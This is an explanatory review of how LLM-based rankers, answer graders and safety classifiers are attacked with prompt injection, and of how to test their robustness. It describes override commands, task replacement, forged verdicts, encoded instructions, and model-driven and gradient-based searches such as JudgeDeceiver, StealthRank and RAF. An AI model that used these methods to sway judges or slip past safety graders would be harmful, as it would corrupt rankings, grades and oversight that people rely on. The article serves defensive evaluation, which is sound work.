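# Robustness of language-model rankers and judges to adversarial prompts

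## How language models rank, grade and filter text

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies and researchers now use such models as judges. They give the model some text and an instruction to evaluate it, then treat the output as a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two texts, an ordering of many, or a label. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) write this as $R = P_\theta(X, C)$, where $X$ is the material being judged, $C$ is the context containing the instructions and criteria, $P_\theta$ is the model and $R$ is the verdict.

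The system's operator controls $C$, but $X$ is usually written by someone else, often someone who cares about $R$, such as a shop that wants the top search result or a student who wants a higher mark. A judge is robust to the extent that such people cannot change its verdict by adding words that leave the text's real quality unchanged.

### Three jobs

A ranker orders documents by their relevance to a query. Search systems typically work in two stages. A fast method such as BM25, which scores documents by the query words they contain, gathers perhaps a hundred candidates, and the ranker then reorders them. For the query "how long do cooked lentils keep", BM25 may give a high score to a soup recipe that repeats "cooked" and "lentils" in every paragraph. A good ranker places the recipe below a food-safety page that gives the number of days.

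Other judges grade or compare answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare two chatbots' answers to a question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds and a follow-up asking for three examples of the effect on daily life. One chatbot mostly repeated that the money supply would increase, while the other discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred the answer with real examples and explained why. Developers use such verdicts to compare and train models, so if a trick causes a judge to make a mistake, a model trained on its verdicts can learn that mistake.

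A safety grader labels a request or a reply as harmful or safe. It should label "How do I kill a Python process?" as safe despite the verb, and a request for help with poisoning a neighbour as harmful. A chat service can use a safety grader to filter every message, and researchers use the same sort of model to count how often a chatbot misbehaves in a safety test. *AprielGuard* (2025) presents a recent safety grader and catalogues attacks ranging from Base64-encoded text to forged conversation turns.

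### Pointwise, pairwise, setwise and listwise judging

An operator who uses a language model to rank a hundred documents has to decide how many to put in each prompt. That choice determines how much computation the ranking takes and what an adversarial document can influence.

In pointwise judging the model sees the query and one document. It might have to answer "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the passage answers the query. To turn a row of yeses into an order, the operator reads off the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words and computes a score such as

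$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

Another pointwise method has the model estimate how probable the user's query would be as a question about the passage. Both methods need the model's internal probabilities, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević et al., 2025) calls pointwise ranking unsuitable for closed models like GPT-4. A grader that writes down a mark from 1 to 10 is also pointwise, but it doesn't need those probabilities.

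In pairwise judging, the model reads two documents and answers with the letter of the better one. Comparing every pair of $n$ documents takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls, but a sorting algorithm avoids most of them. Heapsort, for instance, arranges the documents in a tree in which each parent ranks above its children. It then removes the top document, restores the order of the tree, and repeats until it has the number of top results the operator wants.

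In setwise judging, the model is given a small set of documents, perhaps three or four, and picks the best. One call can then compare a parent with several children, which makes the tree flatter. In listwise judging, the model is given a numbered list and outputs the numbers in order of relevance. If the list is too long for the model's input, the operator slides a window over it, usually from the bottom up, so that good documents move a little further up the list with each call.

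Podolak and colleagues repeated an earlier study of setwise ranking and counted the calls to the model. The figures below are for ranking 100 candidates per query from a standard web-search test set (TREC 2019) with the smallest of three models from Flan-T5, an older open family from Google.

| Way of judging | The model sees | The model outputs | Calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Query and one document | Yes or no, or a score | 100 judgements, which run in a few batches |
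| Pairwise | Query and two documents | Letter of the better one | 4,950 for all pairs; about 231 with heapsort |
| Setwise | Query and a small set | Letter of the best one | About 125 with heapsort |
| Listwise | Query and a numbered list | The numbers in order | 245 with a sliding window of four |

Comparing all pairs, which took 4,950 calls, improved the ranking very little. It scored 0.666 on nDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the top ten results put the most relevant documents first, and took 460 seconds per query. Setwise heapsort scored 0.669 in under 11 seconds. Pointwise yes/no judging scored 0.654 in about 3 seconds, though it fell further behind with the largest Flan-T5. *SPD* (2026) also rates setwise as the best trade-off among methods that need no training. The windows in these experiments were small because Flan-T5's input limit is 512 tokens. Long-context models can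 take in more text, and *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) works with the whole pool of candidates.

Grading answers involves the same choice between pointwise and pairwise methods. Zheng and colleagues call these "single answer grading" and "pairwise comparison", and either can include a reference solution. They found that pairwise comparison is prone to position bias, in which the order of the answers affects the verdict. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 24%. Their cautious remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of calls.

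For an attacker, it matters whether a document shares the prompt with its competitors. In a pointwise prompt, a planted sentence can only try to raise its own document's score. In a pairwise, setwise or listwise prompt, the competing documents are also present, and the sentence can try to decide the comparison directly. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Ranking Blind Spot* that comparison gives an attacker openings that judging a single document does not. However, they tested only pairwise, setwise and listwise rankers, as did Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who repeated and extended the work in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. Neither study shows that pointwise rankers are safer. The sorting method also affects whether an attack succeeds. A document low in a heap has to win at every level on its way up, so a trick that works half the time may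 look alarming in a test on single pairs but still seldom carry the document to first place.

### How a judge's prompt comes together

Here is what a pairwise ranker receives for the lentil search, in order.

| Text in the prompt | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Decide which passage answers the query better. Reply with one letter, A or B. | The operator |
| Query: how long do cooked lentils keep | The person searching |
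| Passage A: (full text of the soup recipe) | The owner of the recipe site |
| Passage B: (full text of the food-safety page) | The food-safety agency |
| Better passage: | The operator |

The right-hand column is only for the reader. Software joins the pieces in the left-hand column, splits the result into tokens and feeds them to the model as one long sequence, with no record of who wrote each token. The model then predicts the next token. The operator hopes it will be "A" or "B", chosen for good reasons.

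Developers of chat models add special tokens that mark where each type of message begins. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) list four types: system messages from the application's developer, user messages, the model's own outputs, and the outputs of tools such as web search. Many applications lose the benefit of these markers by pasting everything into a single template of the form "summarize the following text". Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put the task in the system message and the outside text in a separate user message. A ranker built that way at least has a marker between the operator's first line and the two passages, but it has none between passage A and passage B. Operators separate the passages with written labels, as Zheng and colleagues did with lines announcing the start and end of each assistant's answer, but these labels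 are ordinary text that anyone can type.

The special markers are also tokens in the sequence. Developers can train a model to treat the text after a marker differently, but the model's design does not enforce the difference, whereas a database can prevent a customer's name from running as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes current defences as attempts to separate instructions from data in models that have no built-in separation. The Record reported the agency's hypothetical example of an attack on a judge, in which a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it, and the system follows that instruction when it should only have read it.

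### Two ways to go wrong

The owner of the soup recipe might add a sentence asking the ranker to place the recipe first. The ranker may follow this request for either of two reasons, which Qian and colleagues call boundary confusion and priority confusion.

Boundary confusion means that the model mistakes content for instructions, for example by processing a sentence from a web page as if the operator had written it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the best evidence of this. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output). They then trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the markers varied, the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. When the researchers ran them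 on text whose style and marker disagreed, the results followed the style more than the marker. In one model, text that sounded like a user's message scored 99.7% as user text under the correct marker and still scored 87.6% under the marker for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The study tested chatbots and agents, not judges, but a judge processes its prompt through the same mechanism, and a passage that sounds like an operator is easy to write.

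Priority confusion means that the model gives the wrong instruction precedence. It may well process an instruction as part of a web page and still follow it. Wallace and colleagues attribute most attacks on applications to this lack of "instruction privileges", since models often gave a developer's system message no more weight than text from strangers. They proposed a fixed order, with system messages above user messages and both above third-party content, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. The model should still follow lower-priority instructions that are consistent with the higher ones, so a user may ask a car-sales bot to speak Spanish.

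Wallace and colleagues argue that in closed tasks, such as summarizing a given text, a model should not follow any instructions inside the text. In one of their training examples, the model must list the main verbs in an input that contains commands, and the correct reply lists the verbs in those commands. Ranking and grading are also closed tasks, so the same rule should apply to them. If a passage tells the ranker to put it first, the ranker should treat the request as part of the passage, with little relevance to the query.

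Clearer separation of the judged text is meant to reduce boundary confusion, while training on conflicts between instructions is meant to reduce priority confusion. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two together as the common diagnosis of why injections work. A verdict alone does not show which one occurred because, as Ye and colleagues point out, a model that misreads a role can produce the same output as one that reads it correctly but ignores the hierarchy. Qian and colleagues measured only outputs, not the rankers' internals, so their account of why rankers fail is a reasonable inference from attack results.

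### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A prompt injection, such as the line in the CV, places instructions inside material that a model was only meant to process. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the application's user types it and indirect when it arrives in third-party content such as a web page. Most attacks on rankers are indirect, because the page's owner doesn't interact with the search system.

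A jailbreak is text meant to make a model abandon its rules, especially the safety behaviour its developers trained into it. Simon Willison (2024), the British programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep confusing it with jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, so a harmful request alone does not qualify. However, OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes widely used lists of software risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection* (2025).

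Papers on rankers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" even more loosely. Yin and colleagues describe injections hidden in candidate documents as "jailbreak prompt attacks", although the injected text asks for a better rank and breaks no safety rule. In this literature, "jailbreak" usually means a forceful prompt injection. The distinction matters because a model that reliably refuses to explain bomb-making may still follow a hidden instruction to rank a recipe higher. A message screened by a safety grader may contain both a jailbreak aimed at the chatbot and an injection aimed at the grader.

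### Early history

Language models were used for ranking before chatbots existed; *SPD* traces yes/no relevance scoring to MonoT5, a system from 2020. Attacks became public in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a sentence submitted for translation could redirect a translation bot running on GPT-3. According to The Decoder, Willison named the problem prompt injection. Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first well-known study of it, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which tested simple handwritten inputs that either replaced GPT-3's goal or extracted its hidden prompt. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker could influence a system such as Microsoft's Bing Chat without interacting with it, by planting instructions in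 a page for it to retrieve. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study of models as judges and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also tested a mild attack, in which they padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists. It fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Developers have since trained models specifically for judging, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, which *FairJudge* (2026) surveys. Research on the security of judges has grown more slowly; Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 publications for their 2026 review and kept 45.

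## Choosing the attacks a judge must withstand

A tester cannot try every attack on a judge, so testing begins with a threat model, which is a description of the people who might attack the judge. It must specify which text the attacker writes, what they can see of the judge, how many tries they get, and what verdict they want. These details differ a good deal from one use of a judge to another.

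| Attacker | Text they write | What they see | Tries | Verdict they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the soup recipe | One page among many candidates | The page's place in the results | One each time the search engine re-reads the page | A high place, for many queries |
| Student with an essay | The whole essay | A mark, perhaps weeks later | One | A higher mark |
| Developer entering a chatbot on a leaderboard | Answers to questions known in advance | Often the judge's prompt, sometimes its weights | Unlimited practice on a private copy | A win over any opponent |
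| User of a filtered chat service | The request, and indirectly the reply | Whether the message got through | As many as the service tolerates | The label "safe" |

*Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the leaderboard case, in which the attacker knows the question, writes one of the answers and has read the judge's prompt, because benchmark papers usually print it. The attacker does not know the competing answers, how many there are, or where in the prompt their own answer will appear. The attack is white-box, meaning that it uses the judge's weights, whereas a black-box attacker sees only outputs. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) considers an attacker with even less access, who never uses the judge before submitting. This attacker develops the text on a surrogate, a different model that they can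 run themselves, and hopes that it will also work on the judge.

If the tester is unsure whether an attacker could know the judge's prompt, it is safer to assume so, because a judge that relies on a secret prompt is no longer safe once someone publishes that prompt.

What counts as a successful attack depends on the verdict the attacker wants. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, measured how far a product climbed on average, while Shi and colleagues counted only outright wins. An attack that lifts a page from eighth place to third, which would probably satisfy the recipe owner, does well by the first measure but fails by the second.

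### Attacks that a person can write

The table below lists the main families, roughly in order of the effort they take.

| Family | What the attacker needs | What stays visible in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request or persuasion | Nothing | Praise or pleading, which honest texts also contain |
| Override command | A guess that a model will read the text | Commands addressed to a machine |
| Task or criterion replacement | An idea of the judge's task and answer format | A second set of instructions or definitions |
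| Forged output | The layout of the judge's prompt | Copied labels, or a verdict where none belongs |
| Disguised text | A judge that can decode the disguise | Encoded strings, odd characters or a change of language |
| Search by a second model | Many replies from the judge or a surrogate | Fluent text, often pushy |
| Search over words or tokens | Weights or probabilities, from the judge or a surrogate | Gibberish, unless the search also rewards readable text |

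A plain request asks for a good verdict or asserts that the text deserves one. Shi and colleagues' handwritten baseline was a sentence of this kind, declaring that the answer met the instruction precisely. Of the two open models used as judges, OpenChat-3.5 picked the attacker's answer in only about 10% of comparisons and Mistral-7B in about 20%. Even these rates overstate the effect. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B picked the praised answer 18.8% of the time but chose it in both positions in just 0.2% of cases, so nearly all of the apparent success came from the order of the answers.

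Persuasion is a subtler attack that contains no command, so a filter that searches for commands will not detect it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions from six mathematics benchmarks, and the judges' scores rose by up to 8% on average. Appeals to consistency had the largest effect. Larger models were not much safer, and prompts written to counter the persuasion did not eliminate the effect. A rise of 8% will rarely be enough for a very poor answer to pass, but it could be enough for a borderline one.

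An override command tells the judge to ignore its instructions and return a particular verdict. Perez and Ribeiro's early attacks on GPT-3 were of this type. The command can succeed through boundary confusion or priority confusion, and the attacker needs no access to the judge. Because the command makes no sense to a human reader, a website owner may hide it, for instance by placing it outside the visible window. Software that extracts the page's text will still pass it to the model.

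Task replacement gives the judge a different task whose correct answer is the attacker's document. The output still has the form that the operator's software expects, such as a single letter, so nothing looks broken. Criterion replacement keeps the task but redefines what counts as relevant or good in terms that the attacker's text satisfies. Qian and colleagues tested both on rankers that compare documents. Criterion replacement may be harder to notice in a judge that explains itself, because the explanation can be coherent under the wrong definition.

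A forged output imitates the text that surrounds the document in the judge's prompt. The attacker might end the document with a copy of the operator's label and then add what looks like a finished verdict. Once a verdict appears in the prompt, the most likely continuation is often the same verdict. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed role markers in the models they studied, which suggests why this could work even when the real markers are intact. The attacker has to know or guess the layout, but a close guess may be enough.

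An attacker can disguise the instruction in any of these attacks by encoding it in Base64, breaking up its words with unusual characters or writing it in another language, so that a filter for suspicious phrases misses it. The attack works only if the judge can still decipher the instruction, so a more capable judge can be more vulnerable. An encoded string stands out in a recipe, but a sentence in Portuguese may not if the search engine covers Portuguese pages.

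### Search by a second model

Handwritten attacks depend on what the tester can think of. Pfrommer and colleagues instead used a second language model to propose wordings and revise them based on the results. They attacked a conversational search engine, which retrieves web pages and writes a recommendation from them. They ranked products by the order in which the answer mentioned them. With eight products, the first mentioned scored 8, the last scored 1, and an omitted product scored 0.

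Their method adapts an earlier jailbreaking technique called Tree of Attacks with Pruning. Each round has the same steps.

1. The attacking model considers the earlier wordings on a branch, the answers they produced and the scores they earned, and writes several new versions.
2. The search engine's model answers twice for each new version, and the program averages the promoted product's score.
3. If the average exceeds 7, the search stops. With two answers, that requires at least one first place and nothing worse than second.
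4. Otherwise the program keeps the best few versions and starts the next round from those.

The attacker needs the judge's replies but not its weights. Pfrommer and colleagues ran the search in 50 product categories, each time promoting the product that ranked lowest without an attack. The right-hand column below shows each gain divided by the largest possible gain.

| Model writing the recommendation | Average gain in score | Share of possible gain |
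|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the better model but was easier to manipulate, so capability alone did not bring robustness. The last row shows whether the attacks transferred to Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity. Pfrommer and colleagues could not edit the text that reached Sonar, so they took the wordings they had found by attacking GPT-4 Turbo, put each one fifteen times into a copy of the product's web page, hosted the copies and gave Sonar the addresses. The products still rose by almost three places.

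Two answers per wording are weak evidence for choosing a winner, because a mediocre wording can do well twice by chance. A tester using this method should therefore run the winning text many more times before recording its success rate. Pfrommer and colleagues kept the number low to save money and noted that a company promoting a single product could afford a much more thorough search.

*StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) later tested the tree search against four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack still worked, bringing products to an average rank of between 2.07 and 2.84 in lists of eight taken from the same product pages. But it was often detectable, since between half and three quarters of the texts contained blunt promotional phrases from a list of banned words. The attacking model tends to write in an exaggerated sales style.

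### Search over words and tokens

A program can also find attacks by trying words one at a time and keeping whatever raises the score. Raina and colleagues did this to find universal phrases, which work on any text, so a student could learn one and append it to every essay. Their surrogate was Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters. The program appended each word from an English word list to a few dozen sample texts, kept the word that raised the average score most, and then searched for the next word in the same way.

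A four-word attack raised a pointwise grader's score close to its maximum of 5. Pairwise judging was much more robust. The pairwise figures in the table are the attacked text's average chance of winning, in percent.

| What the surrogate judged | Pointwise score, clean and attacked | Pairwise chance of winning, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of summaries | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.00 → 51.34 |
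| Consistency of summaries | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.00 → 57.10 |
| Overall quality of chat replies | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.00 → 53.94 |
| Continuity of chat replies | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.00 → 54.06 |

Raina and colleagues explain the gap by the different effects an adversarial phrase must have. The phrase only has to push a pointwise grader into some unusual region where the model gives high scores, but with a pairwise judge it must make the judge prefer the text containing it over whatever text it is compared with.

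They then tried the pointwise phrases on Llama 2, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. All three gave much higher marks for the continuity of chat replies. The phrases transferred less consistently for summaries, and more weakly when the larger models graded overall quality. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible to shorter phrases, perhaps because the later words in longer ones were fitted to quirks of the surrogate.

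Phrases of this kind are not grammatical English, so a filter based on perplexity might catch them. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A value of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The figures Raina and colleagues report are less encouraging than their description of the filter as fairly effective. For two-word phrases aimed at the overall quality of summaries, the best threshold caught 98.8% of the attacked texts, but only 53.9% of the texts it flagged were attacked. Half of the test texts were clean, so the filter must have flagged more than four in five clean texts. It did better on four-word phrases in chat replies, where it caught 85% of the attacked texts and 78.5% of the texts it flagged were attacked.

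#### Using the gradient

A model's weights allow a much more efficient search. The attacker first writes down the output they want, for example a sentence in which the judge names answer B as the better one. Call this output $t$, the rest of the prompt $x$ and the added tokens $\delta$. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\log P_\theta(t \mid x, \delta).$$

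This quantity, the loss, is large when the judge is unlikely to produce $t$ and approaches zero as $t$ becomes certain. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, and 90% gives about 0.1.

Twenty added tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, allow too many combinations to try them all. The gradient of the loss gives a quick estimate of how much it would help to swap any token in the vocabulary into any position. These estimates are crude because tokens cannot change by small amounts, so the program uses them only to make a shortlist. It then measures the true loss for a random batch of swaps from the shortlist, keeps the best one and repeats. Zou and colleagues introduced this procedure for jailbreaks in 2023 under the name Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

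JudgeDeceiver, the attack by Shi and colleagues, adapts GCG to pairwise judges. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{enhancement}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

The first part is the loss on the whole desired sentence, as above. The second is the same loss on the single token that names the winner, such as "B". The third is the perplexity of the added text, to keep it from looking too strange. Since the attacker does not know the competing answers, GPT-3.5 writes stand-ins, and the program sums the loss over every position the attacker's answer could take. The resulting text should therefore win in any position, even against answers that were not used to optimize it.

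Shi and colleagues tested 20 questions, each with 50 competing answers from various chatbots. In the first version of the paper, the attacked answer won 88% to 89% of comparisons judged by OpenChat-3.5 and 91% to 93% of those judged by Mistral-7B. In 79% to 87% of cases, it won both when shown first and when shown second. Plain GCG reached only about 30% on OpenChat-3.5 and 40% on Mistral-7B.

Small choices in the set-up changed how often attacks succeeded. In tests on one question with Mistral-7B, an attack succeeded 97% of the time when the search started from a repeated ordinary word and 70% when it started from a row of exclamation marks. An attack prepared with lists of four answers succeeded 98% of the time on lists of four and 79% on lists of five. A poor result from a single gradient search therefore doesn't show that a judge is robust, because the search may have started from a bad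 point.

The first comparison with handwritten attacks was lopsided because the handwritten text was the mild self-praise described earlier and contained no command. Al Masoud and colleagues report later success rates of 89% to 99% on four open models, compared with about 40% for the best manual attack. By then Shi and colleagues had also tried JudgeDeceiver on search, tool selection and the labelling of training data, and had found that three existing detectors, two of them based on perplexity, did not stop it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used no gradients. It drew short, natural-looking tokens from the judge's own predictions and turned "No" into "Yes" on most of the judges and datasets it covered.

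#### Keeping the text readable

Without a penalty for strangeness, gradient search produces rubbish. Tang and colleagues measured an earlier gradient attack on product rankers, Kumar and Lakkaraju's Strategic Text Sequence (STS), and found perplexities from about 1,700 to 196,000. Their own attack, StealthRank, minimises a sum of three terms, which they call an energy:

$$E = \lambda_1 E_{\text{rank}} + \lambda_2 E_{\text{fluency}} + \lambda_3 E_{\text{n-gram}}.$$

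StealthRank's ranking term is again the loss on the desired output, here a list that opens with the target product. The fluency term favours tokens the model would expect at each position, and the n-gram term penalises promotional phrases such as "top choice". StealthRank optimises token scores rather than swapping tokens. It gives every possible token at every position a score, adjusts all the scores by gradient steps with some random noise, and then picks the highest-scoring token at each position.

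The resulting texts had perplexities between 51 and 110, compared with 13 to 35 for the tree search. In a trial on coffee machines, 62% of the texts produced with the ranking term alone contained a banned word, compared with 6% of those produced with all three terms. Increasing the weight of the fluency term raised the share to 88%, because fluent text about why a product should rank first tends to use the word "first". Readability and inconspicuousness are separate goals, so a filter that checks only for unreadable text or only for banned words can miss attacks that the other check would catch.

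Rank Anything First (RAF), from Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, builds its text from left to right. At each step it chooses a token by a weighted sum of a ranking loss and a readability loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = w_{\text{tar}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}(x') + w_{\text{read}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the candidate token. The weight on readability changes as the text grows. When the model is nearly certain what word should come next, the weight is high, since any other word would look odd. When many words would fit, it is low and the program can choose the one that helps the product most.

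Optimizing for readability weakened the attack slightly in JudgeDeceiver, where success rose from 97% to 98% without the perplexity term, but strengthened it in RAF. On lists of ten products, the average rank in RAF was 3.69 with both the ranking and readability terms and 5.01 with the ranking term alone. Xing and colleagues report that the search also had trouble settling on any text when it used only the ranking term.

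RAF's texts read like ordinary sales copy. One falsely credits a book called *The Lost Expedition* with a Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. A ranker that moves the book up for this reason is responding to a false claim about the product rather than a planted instruction, so training a judge to ignore commands would not obviously help. RAF is weaker at scale because it tends to find the same few phrases for similar products, and an operator could notice a hundred listings with identical wording.

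### Why there is no single scale of strength

Tests by Tang and colleagues suggest that running only the strongest known attack is not enough. The figures are average ranks after the attack, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Judge and product set | StealthRank | Tree search | STS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, lists of ten | 1.46 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lists of eight | 1.98 | 2.84 | 5.18 |
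| Mistral-7B, lists of ten | 1.46 | 4.30 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna-7B, lists of ten | 2.50 | 2.40 | 5.80 |

On lists of ten, STS beat the tree search against Llama but lost to it against Mistral. Against Llama, the order of these two attacks also reversed when the product set changed. StealthRank led in three rows and was level with the tree search, or slightly behind it, in the fourth. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, but the table doesn't support a fixed ranking of attacks.

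Xing and colleagues did not reproduce StealthRank's reported ranking when they re-tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. Its average rank was between 5.20 and 7.34, depending on the product category. In a list of ten, a product with no attack should average about 5.5, so in some categories StealthRank appears to have had no effect or to have worsened the product's ranking. Xing and colleagues say that the original test always put the target product last in the list, whereas they shuffled the order. Tang and colleagues, however, say that they also shuffled the order in the original test, and fixed the target in last place only while preparing the text. The two descriptions can hardly both be right. Xing and colleagues also limited every attack to 30 tokens, which may account for part of the difference.

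The same paper's own attack, RAF, appears not to have transferred to GPT-5.1. RAF texts prepared on Llama-3.1-8B gave camera listings an average rank of 3.37 on that model and between 3.32 and 3.92 on three other small open models, but 5.76 on OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1. Xing and colleagues call the GPT-5.1 result partially effective, but it is slightly worse than the 5.5 they expect with no attack. They say they do not claim to compromise closed rankers reliably.

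The form of judging can also reverse a conclusion. Raina and colleagues recommended pairwise judging as a defence because their universal phrases had little effect on it. JudgeDeceiver beats pairwise judges about nine times in ten, using the judge's weights to prepare a separate text for each question. *Can You Trick the Grader?* found that pairwise judges are also susceptible to persuasion, which requires neither the weights nor a separate text for each question. Raina and colleagues therefore showed only that pairwise judging resists one kind of attack, a short phrase that has to work on every input.

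Most of the judges in these experiments are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are little guide to how a judge deployed now would perform. The test procedures are more applicable to current judges than the failure rates are. A sensible test includes at least one attack from every family that the threat model allows, with at least one found by searching against the actual judge. It reports results for each family separately, because an average would hide which one works. For the student's essay, the test set might include persuasion, commands, a forged mark and phrases found on a surrogate. For the leaderboard, it also needs gradient search if the judge's weights are public.

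### Counting repeated tries

Suppose that an attack succeeds 5% of the time. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the attacker can try. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each try succeeds with probability 0.05, independently of the others, an attacker gets through at least once in 20 tries with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$, and in 50 tries with probability 0.92. A 5% success rate might be acceptable when a student submits one essay, but it is poor for a safety grader that lets a user rephrase a request many times.

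Tries are seldom fully independent, and the error can go either way. If the judge is deterministic, sending the same text twenty times counts as one try. Even if the wording changes each time, the 5% may be an average over very different cases. If half of the questions are immune and the attack works 10% of the time on the other half, the average is still 5%, but twenty tries succeed on only about 44% of questions. At the extreme, if the attack always works on 5% of questions and never on the rest, twenty tries succeed on 5%. This kind of variation always lowers the chance of success below the formula's answer.

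In the tree search, the attacker learns from each try and builds on the best earlier wordings, so the tenth try has better odds than the first. A tester therefore can't predict much about the search's final success from the success rate of first attempts. But the attacker needs feedback to learn from. A website owner can check the search results every morning, while a job applicant may never hear back. An attacker can also practice on a surrogate or a private copy of the judge without making any visible tries, so limiting the number of submissions does not limit the search.

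*Position* (2025), a critique of safety evaluations, lists confusing single-try with many-try attacks among the field's common faults. An attack that succeeds on 60% of questions with one text each is a very different threat from one that reaches 60% with the best of a hundred texts. The tester should therefore record the number of tries next to every success rate, and whether the attacker saw the judge's replies between tries.

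## Running a before-and-after test and measuring the change

The tester has the judge decide every case at least twice, once without the attack and once with it, and counts the verdicts that change. Without the first run, the tester couldn't tell whether a recipe that came first after its owner added an attack would have come first anyway.

### The basic comparison

1. In the clean run, the judge decides every case with nothing added, and the tester stores the verdicts.
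2. The tester picks a target that lost in each case, such as the passage the ranker rejected, an essay below the pass mark or a request that the safety grader correctly labelled as harmful.
3. The tester inserts the attack into the target and changes nothing else.
4. The judge decides every case again, with the same competing texts in the same order, the same prompt, and the same model and settings.

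Qian et al. and Yin et al. tested rankers this way. Statisticians call the design paired because it compares each target with itself. A food blog that nearly answers the lentil question needs less help to rank highly than a page about tractors, but each page's strengths and weaknesses are the same in both runs.

The tester chooses targets that lost the clean run, because if a target had already won, a second win wouldn't show whether the attack worked. The result therefore applies only to texts that would otherwise have lost, and it depends on how badly they lost. The success rate will usually be higher for targets that nearly won than for irrelevant pages, so the write-up should include the targets' relevance grades or clean scores.

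The test documents should be about as long as the ones the judge will handle in use. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) inserted attacks into papers, CVs, code changes and email threads that ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to resist injections, the same kind of attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on three older benchmarks with short inputs and 78% of the time on the long documents. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, but in a separate experiment, adding harmless context had an effect by itself. Attacks in the middle or at the end of a document also worked more often than attacks at the front, so the tester should fix the position in advance or test several.

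The provider of a commercial model may update the judge between the clean run and the attacked run. The simplest protection is to mix clean and attacked cases in one session and record the model version with every verdict.

### Swapped order, neutral text and repeated runs

When the judge compares two texts, position bias can make a useless attack look effective, as it did for the handwritten self-praise that Shi and colleagues tried on Mistral-7B. The tester therefore runs each comparison in both orders and counts a win only if the target wins both times. A list of ten documents has too many orders to test them all, so the tester can pick a few at random and use the same ones in every run.

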